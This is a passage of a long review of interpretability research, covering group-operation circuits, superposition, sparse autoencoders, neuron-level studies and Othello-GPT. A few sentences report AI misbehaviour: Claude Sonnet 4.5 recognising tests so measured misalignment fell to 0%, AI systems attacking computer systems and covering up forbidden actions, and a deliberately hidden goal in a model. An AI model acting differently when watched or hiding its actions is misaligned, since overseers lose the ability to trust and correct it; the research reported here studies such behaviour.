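Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that before the ReLU, nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. This could help a neuron check, for example, whether the card from place 1 ends up in place 3. Places 1, 2 and 3 could be given the numbers 1, 0 and −1. The first shuffle would then add the number of the place to which it sends the card, and the second would subtract the number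 of the place from which it fills place 3. If the two places are the same, the card ends up in place 3 and the total is zero. Any other total means that the card ends up elsewhere, and the network can favour answers that put it elsewhere.

A ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so it misses some of the cases in which the card ends up elsewhere. A partner neuron with opposite signs can detect them. Stander and colleagues reasoned that an absolute value would do what the two neurons do together, so they replaced the ReLUs in the trained networks with absolute values. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

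They also argued that much of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. In the three-card example, the trace equals the number of cards that the candidate answer and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. This gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the right answer, and 1 − 1 = 0 or 0 − 1 = −1 for a wrong one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same pattern of outputs as one that calculates traces. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 for a shuffle made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

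Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judged both accounts incomplete. Both describe individual neurons correctly, but neither explains exactly how the neurons combine to give the answer. Their own account adds the corners of the triangle. A shuffle of three cards moves each corner to another corner, and a neuron can measure how far along some fixed direction the moved corner lies. The numbers 1, 0 and −1 in the example could be such measurements, because the corners of an equilateral triangle are evenly spaced along a direction parallel to one side. All shuffles that send a given corner to the same place give the same measurement, which explains the cosets, and the measurement is a weighted sum of matrix entries, which explains the evidence for matrices.

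For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of the 5² = 25 ordered pairs. This neuron count explains why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The set learned less often needs at least ten points, and so at least 10² = 100 neurons.

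### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues also preferred their account because they could use it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which this network scores the right answer above every other answer, and then a limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right, so the share of such inputs is a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also measure its accuracy, so the proof is only interesting if it takes less work than that.

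They tried this on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Corner account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

Few networks were near the average for the corner account. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the account, for example because some pairs of corners were missing, although these networks also had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe.

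A failed proof does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues admit that their version of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true and got similar results, so passing those interventions was weaker evidence than it had seemed. A successful proof is stronger evidence, because it shows that whatever the explanation leaves out is too small to change the answers. It does not rule out other explanations, since a different description of the same network might support an equally short proof.

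### Which rivals remain

| Explanation | Current standing |
|---|---|
| Clock and pizza | Both correct, for different networks, and both special cases of a more general algorithm |
| Clock, for a network with constant attention | Refuted, because the outputs depend on the distance between the two numbers |
| Matrices and cosets, as descriptions of single neurons | Both correct, and the corner account implies both |
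| Matrix multiplication as a step in the hidden layer | Doubtful, since nobody has shown how the ReLUs would do it except with single numbers |
| The "Donkey Kong transistor" | Refuted by the chip's known design |
| Exclusive-or formulas with 0 and 1 swapped | The same explanation |
| Different locations for "at least one input is on" | Tied under the tests used |
| Networks for which the corner proof failed | No complete explanation yet |

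McCracken and colleagues think the work on cosets refutes the matrix account, while Wu and colleagues built their own account partly on the matrix one. They differ mostly in which of its claims they have in mind. The claim that neurons are weighted sums of matrix entries has held up in every network Wu and colleagues examined, but the claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices has gained no support.

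The ties in the exclusive-or networks may be partly due to the kind of explanation that Méloux and colleagues allowed, which reduces each activation to true or false and ignores its size. Size distinguished the counting description from the logical one in the first section, and the sizes of the outputs distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. Fewer explanations would probably tie if they had to predict the actual numbers, but nobody has repeated the exhaustive search with such explanations.

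All of these rival explanations assume that a network's activations stand for something, whether truth values, numbers or shuffles. Choosing the pizza explanation over the clock explanation therefore does not favour one framework over another. A cognitivist can say that the pizza network follows a rule for adding numbers, and a connectionist can reply that it has no separate symbol for any number and instead represents each one as positions on several circles at once.

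## Measurements on large networks and the dispute over single neurons

Nobody can try every input on a large network or list all its circuits, so researchers have to pick out parts small enough to study. Since 2020 they have disagreed about whether the single neuron, the obvious choice, is the right part. Much of the disagreement goes back to one neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors.

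### A neuron for cats and cars

One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs "polysemantic", and considered them a major challenge to explaining networks circuit by circuit. Suppose a later neuron has a large positive weight on this one. If the earlier neuron detected only cats, the weight would mean that cats are evidence for whatever the later neuron detects. Because it also detects cars, the weight could be there for either. If a neuron has ten such inputs with two meanings each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone could "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

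Superposition became the leading explanation for these neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 using small ReLU networks and artificial data. On this account, there are more useful features than neurons in a network, but most features are absent from most inputs. The features can therefore overlap with only occasional confusion between them.

Two neurons are enough to show how three features can overlap. Suppose each feature, when present, adds this pair of numbers to the activations:

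cat: (0.87, 0.5)

car: (−0.87, 0.5)

sunset: (0, −1)

The pairs point 120° apart when drawn as arrows. A later unit detects whether a feature is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pair, adding the results and applying a ReLU.

| Picture contains | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Sunset reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
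| Car | −0.87, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sunset | 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too low when two are, and useless when three are. A layer with more neurons can fit many more features with little overlap. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for 2,048 neurons, compared with 0.5 here.

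The second neuron in the example activates equally for a cat and a car, so anyone who looked at it alone would call it polysemantic. But nothing about cats and cars explains why they share it. If "car" and "sunset" changed places, the network would work just as well, and the neuron would respond to cats and sunsets. This part of the hypothesis is discouraging because it implies that we can learn almost nothing about what the network is doing from what a neuron responds to.

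Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other reasons a neuron might respond to unrelated things. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If a cat adds (0.71, 0.71) to the activations of two neurons and a car adds (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both. But there are only two features for two neurons, and each can be read without interference from the other.

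### Sparse autoencoders and their troubles

If features do overlap, one has to find their directions before studying them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. It turns a layer's activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the rebuilt activations accurate while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. In the example, a successful autoencoder would learn the three pairs of numbers and describe (0.87, 0.5) as "cat, strength 1". It might still make errors, since the readings of 0.5 and 0.5 for a cat with a car would give rebuilt activations of (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1).

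For a few years this was the most popular tool in the field. Three studies from 2025 then cast doubt on whether its results were discoveries about the network.

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared between runs.

Leask and colleagues asked whether the features form a set of canonical units, meaning one that is complete and whose members cannot be broken down further. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed altogether. An autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's features split many of them into parts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

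Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The resulting features got automatic scores, which measure how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, similar to those for trained transformers. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare results like this to a famous embarrassment in neuroscience, a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

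The first of these results is the easiest to reconcile with the idea that autoencoders find real features. If a network has far more than 131,000 of them, two autoencoders could each find a different part of the full list. The results from random networks are harder to reconcile with that idea, although they cast more doubt on the score than on the features. Text has structure of its own, and a random network will still turn the word "Tuesday" into a recognisable pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can pick up. A high score therefore shows that a feature describes something in the text, but does not show whether the network learned to use it. Sutter and colleagues had the same problem with alignment maps that fitted untrained models. Sparse autoencoders have also had practical disappointments. For example, *Methodological disaster zone* notes that they do worse than even simple baselines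 on a benchmark called AxBench.

### Cammarata changes his mind

Nick Cammarata helped find the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and was for years pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. In October 2026, by then at the startup Goodfire, he published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and his colleagues had misread that evidence. He proposes a fairly sweeping working hypothesis that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are, without any unfolding first.

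In this account, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This is a stronger claim than "cats and cars" because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other pictures. The neuron should respond to a V on something that is neither a cat nor a car, and should respond less to a cat whose pose hides the V. These tests matter because any two pictures have some shape in common if one looks long enough. If the neuron failed the tests, "cats and cars" would be the better description.

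Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. He and Chris Olah thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. In terms of the example above, the activations overlap but no unit computes the car reading, so there is no reason to think the network stores "car" there. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other published example.

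The essay's best evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will combine more unrelated things in each neuron. According to Cammarata, the neurons of smaller networks instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

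Because a retrained network is a different network, it shows that messy neurons are avoidable, but not what the messy neurons in the original were doing. To investigate this, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and watched how the neurons that were hardest to interpret developed. They grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory", a pattern he calls recursive generalization. His clearest example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

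The example is persuasive, but it also shows how flexible the idea is, because enough short steps like these can connect almost anything. An observer who saw only the end result might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The training record justifies calling them related, so the theory is easiest to test where someone has kept one.

The essay gives rough figures for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron in such models multiplies two sums, so its activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately.

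| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Earlier figures were much lower. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. Some of the improvement comes from better tools. One tool attributed unrelated functions to a neuron about the *Titanic* because it analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

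Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too seriously, because it depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. The *Titanic* neuron's weak activations, for instance, include other voyages and steam engines. He says he would have left the number out, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

### Evidence from neurons in language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Goodfire did. Their January 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on a simple grammatical task. Llama 3.1 8B receives a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers" and must give "like" a higher probability than "likes". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference, kept the top contributors, and fixed all the others at their average activation.

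They scored the result by its faithfulness, which is the share of the model's preference that the circuit preserves:

(circuit's preference − preference with everything fixed) / (whole model's preference − preference with everything fixed)

If the whole model favoured the right verb by 5 points, the circuit favoured it by 4.6, and the model with everything fixed favoured it by 1, faithfulness would be (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. A circuit of about 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, and circuits of autoencoder features had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured the output of the feedforward layer, after the neurons' contributions have been mixed together. Using the activations before that mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's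 capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by intervening on them.

Arora and colleagues showed that neurons give small circuits, which leaves open whether each neuron is understandable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues took up that question in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feedforward layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

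They first set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on strong activations. For each neuron, they then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

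In one study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back the strong activations that its description predicted, they reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. Some passages written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

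The last two results are more impressive than the first. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy, and a description such as "cat faces or car fronts" would pass the same test even though its halves are unrelated. Replacing a neuron's activations is harder, because the description has to predict their sizes accurately and the rest of the network has to be able to use the replacements. A neuron with several meanings could still pass this harder test. Tigges and colleagues claim that a short description covers a neuron's important activations, not that every neuron has a single meaning.

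Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead look at what neurons add to the model's output. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, which can be negative, so its output may well be more uniform than its inputs. They read these outputs with a version of the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, credit to Anthropic's study of a "workspace" inside language models. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatically generated description of when it activates does not mention John.

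*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier older than InceptionV1, and found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that he expects older architectures to be messy. That would be consistent with his retraining results, but it would also mean that his claim covers fewer networks than the title of his essay suggests.

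### A smaller share and a larger number

The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) reports the same kind of measurement for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if loss may rise by at most 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share of neurons needed on each token fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold.

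| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Fully describing how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would take almost three million words, at ten words for each of the 286,000 neurons. As with Søgaard's giant Naive Bayes classifier, understanding each part would not be enough to follow a decision. Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons because their circuits had to preserve only a choice between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions about whatever comes next.

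The study also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons its method keeps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Counting it raises the share to about 18%, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. Neurons in experts may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may differ there.

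These measurements count how many neurons one would have to read. They don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret, because a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. The title "not already clean" therefore goes a little further than the measurements. A separate study that inneratom-ai is planning would test the 90% figure.

### What counts as one concept

The first replies to Cammarata's essay were blunt. Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Both replied before the companion paper supplied more of the data. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind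 also disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata's figure, if it holds up, would be encouraging for the study of individual neurons, but one can know the main function of most neurons and still have almost no idea how hundreds of thousands of them combine to write a legal argument. Similarly, Jonas and Kording's experiments showed which games stopped working when a transistor was disabled, but not how the chip worked.

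Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The results concern models that anyone can download, so this interest is no reason to reject them, but it is a reason to give extra weight to work from elsewhere, such as that of Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford. Outsiders cannot easily check the most advanced commercial models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks it fairly reasonable to expect some of the findings to carry over to them, but regrets that nobody outside the laboratories knows.

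Part of the quarrel is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use for saying that a unit has a single meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the computation.
- It cannot be split into smaller components.

A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron fails the first, since a password cracker and a Gospel have little in common, but does well on the fourth because it adds the same name both times. The autoencoder feature for "Einstein" would satisfy most people on the first three, yet Leask and colleagues split it. Older studies mostly looked at inputs, while Tigges and colleagues deliberately gave a neuron's computational role priority over the similarity of its inputs. Some of the jump from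 1.7% to 90% may therefore reflect a change of standard as well as better tools and newer models. Cammarata accepts that the exact number depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether to lump together similar idioms in two languages, but he thinks this matters little and cares instead about why things share a neuron.

That question can be tested by experiment. Training InceptionV1 again from different random weights should often pair cats with something other than cars if networks pack features together arbitrarily, but should keep pairing cats with cars if the V shape is responsible. The experiment with smaller networks is another test, and Cammarata reported that its result went against superposition. Neither test depends on how anyone defines a concept, although someone still has to judge whether a small network's categories are merely broad or mixed.

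Even if single neurons proved to be the right units for analyzing a network, that would not fully settle the dispute between the frameworks. A cognitivist would welcome 90% of neurons having one main job, because such neurons look more like symbols than neurons with several mixed jobs do. A connectionist would point to the 286,000 neurons active on a single token as evidence that the processing is distributed.

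### Two laboratories change their aim

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that such ambitious work, including their own, had made disappointing progress. They now start from a practical problem in AI safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

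One group of researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. The group later found it hard to say what a better score meant, and learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

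Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the rest of the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

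The DeepMind team also lists technical obstacles. One is superposition, especially across layers, which Cammarata would now dispute. Another is the error that remains when autoencoders rebuild activations, which "shows no signs of going away". A third is self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers disable. This could affect the sparsity measurements above, because a small rise in loss after removing a neuron may mean either that the neuron did little or that others took over. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a full account would have to cover much more than one pass through the network. The team does not rule out success at complete reverse-engineering, given enough time, and regards it as one bet among several.

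Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026. The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now puts more of its effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so reading only a model's written output may miss more, and the team wants to monitor activations directly. Another reason is a run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they cannot wait for a description of every neuron. The team is also looking for ways to describe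 a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction.

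## Evidence for the cognitivist reading

A cognitivist has to show that some of a network's internal states represent things, and that the rest of the network uses them as representations of those things. Cammarata thinks most neurons have one main job, but even if he is right, that doesn't show that they represent anything.

### Fodor's theory and a weaker claim

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the best-known form of cognitivism, the computational theory of mind. It is modeled on the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes marks on a tape by following fixed rules. The rules depend only on the form of the marks, but suitable rules also produce results that make sense. Shortening "P and Q" to "P", for example, requires no understanding of either sentence, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Fodor held that thinking works the same way, in a "language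 of thought" whose symbols stand for things and combine into larger symbols much as words combine into sentences.

A programmer decides what the marks in a computer stand for. Nobody does this for a brain, so cognitivists need some other account of how its symbols get their meaning. Some of them look to neural networks, because training might produce symbols that nobody assigned. (Fodor did not, and attacked connectionism with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988.)

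When researchers say that a network "represents" something, they may be making either of two claims:

- **The strong claim:** the network operates on discrete symbols, which it can recombine according to rules.
- **The weak claim:** the network has internal states that stand for things, and it uses them as such.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes representations in roughly the weak sense. They are internal states that bear some exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that interact in internal processes to serve a task. The metal strip in a thermostat arguably qualifies without being a sentence in a language of thought, because it bends with the temperature and its bending switches the heating on and off.

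### Three criteria

Smoke carries information about fire, but that alone doesn't make it a representation of fire. One difference, according to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), is that information is always true while a representation may be false. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property of the input:

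- **Information:** the pattern correlates with the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong, so that the network treats an input as having a property it lacks.

The unit h2 in the exclusive-or network meets all three conditions. It is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it carries the information that both are on. Forcing h2 to 0 when both inputs are on changes the output from 0 to 2, which shows that the network uses this information. Forcing h2 to 1 when only one input is on gives 1 − 2·1 = −1, which the final ReLU in Jurafsky and Martin's version turns into 0. This output is wrong for the actual input but would be right if both inputs were on. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar argument about a network that compares pairs of items. When an intervention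 puts part of that network into its "same" state although the items differ, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents them as the same.

But h2 would also meet the criteria for representing how far a count exceeds one, which is its role in the counting description. The criteria are better at showing that a state represents something than at determining what it represents.

Misrepresentation is the most disputed of the three. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties every representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. Without a task, though, it is hard to say when a state is wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which objects that merely look like faces produce the same activity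 in the brain's face area as real faces. This activity is a mistake if the area's task is to detect faces, but not if its task is to detect face-like patterns. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 poses the same problem, because its response to a car is a mistake if its task is to detect cats but correct if its task is to detect V shapes.

Most experiments have concentrated on whether a network uses the information in its activations. A probe can detect a property in those activations even if no later layer uses it. *Use and usability* points out that, in that case, the supposed representation does not help explain the network's behaviour.

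### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5" or "E3", without the rules or any description of the board, and learned to predict the next move.

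After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained 64 probes, one per tile, to tell from the activations whether its tile was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear one has a hidden layer of its own. The table gives the share of tiles the probes got wrong in whichever layer gave the best result.

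| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because a powerful probe might work out the answer by itself. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps, for example, could match an algorithm even to language models with random weights. Here the probe's hidden layer was almost no help on the untrained network, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained one.

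To test whether the network used the information the probe detected, Li and colleagues picked a tile and adjusted the activations until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. Then they checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The results indicated that they could control the network's predictions this way. The network was predicting moves for a position the game had never reached, which is a fair example of misrepresentation.

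Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. Neel Nanda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by relabelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer, and the researchers could change the network's predictions by simply adding and subtracting activations.

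The table shows why the labels matter so much.

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Whose disc it is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Theirs |
| White | Black | Theirs |
| White | White | Mine |

Suppose the network records whether a disc is "mine" and whether black is to move. The disc is white when exactly one of these is true. This is exclusive-or again, which no single weighted sum can compute, so a linear probe for colour was bound to fail. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, and the nonlinear probes presumably did.

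The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of tiles are occupied on average. A probe that always recognised empty tiles but guessed the colours at random would get half of the occupied ones wrong, or 23.5% of all tiles. The linear probes' error rates on trained networks were between 20% and 24%.

So the finding about the network's "form of representation" depended partly on the labels people had used. People see the board in black and white, but according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), "mine" and "yours" suit the network better because it has to produce moves for both players in turn. Linear probes for these labels worked even in a network with a single layer. A failure to find a representation is therefore weak evidence that there is none. But someone who tries enough labels will eventually find a set that fits by chance. Testing the probes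 on new games and intervening on the activations guard against this.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained several language models on the same kinds of game records and examined them with different methods to address perceived weaknesses in the earlier work.

### Orbits without gravity

Othello-GPT does not show that every network which predicts a system well contains a model of how the system works. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested for such a model in a transformer trained on the paths of planets. The transformer learned to predict the paths very well, but that alone does not show that it learned why planets move as they do. Kepler described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance.

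The researchers wanted to know whether the network was closer to Kepler or to Newton. They used an "inductive bias probe", in which they train a network briefly on a new task and test how it extends what it has learned to other cases. Here the task was to state the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the network already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, when the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers, it found a law that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the network failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear.

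One possible reason is that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces. If a planet on a circular orbit has been at 10°, 13° and 16°, it will be at 19° next, which one can work out without knowing any masses. In Othello, by contrast, it is hard to see how anyone could list the legal moves without keeping track of the discs. The result is compatible with the weak claim, because the network may well have had states that stood for angles or the shapes of orbits. But it shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence for any particular representation, even one as useful as force. The test is also indirect, because further training changes the weights. It shows what a network learns easily, which may differ from what the network was using before.

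### A workspace in Claude

Othello has 64 tiles, so researchers knew what to look for, but a large language model deals with almost any subject, and nobody can list in advance what it might represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) takes its list of things to look for from the model's own vocabulary. The study mostly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a method called the Jacobian lens.

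For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activations there would change the activations in the last layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in last layer) / (change in this layer)

The averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention something from what it is about to output. If h is the list of activations at a given point in the network, J·h estimates its effect on the last layer. The model's usual final step then converts this estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activations tend to make the model produce at some point.

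The lens gives every token a direction in the space of activations. Typically, about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such small combinations can express. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds the word "spider" in the model's middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant" by exchanging the amounts of the two directions in the activations and leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

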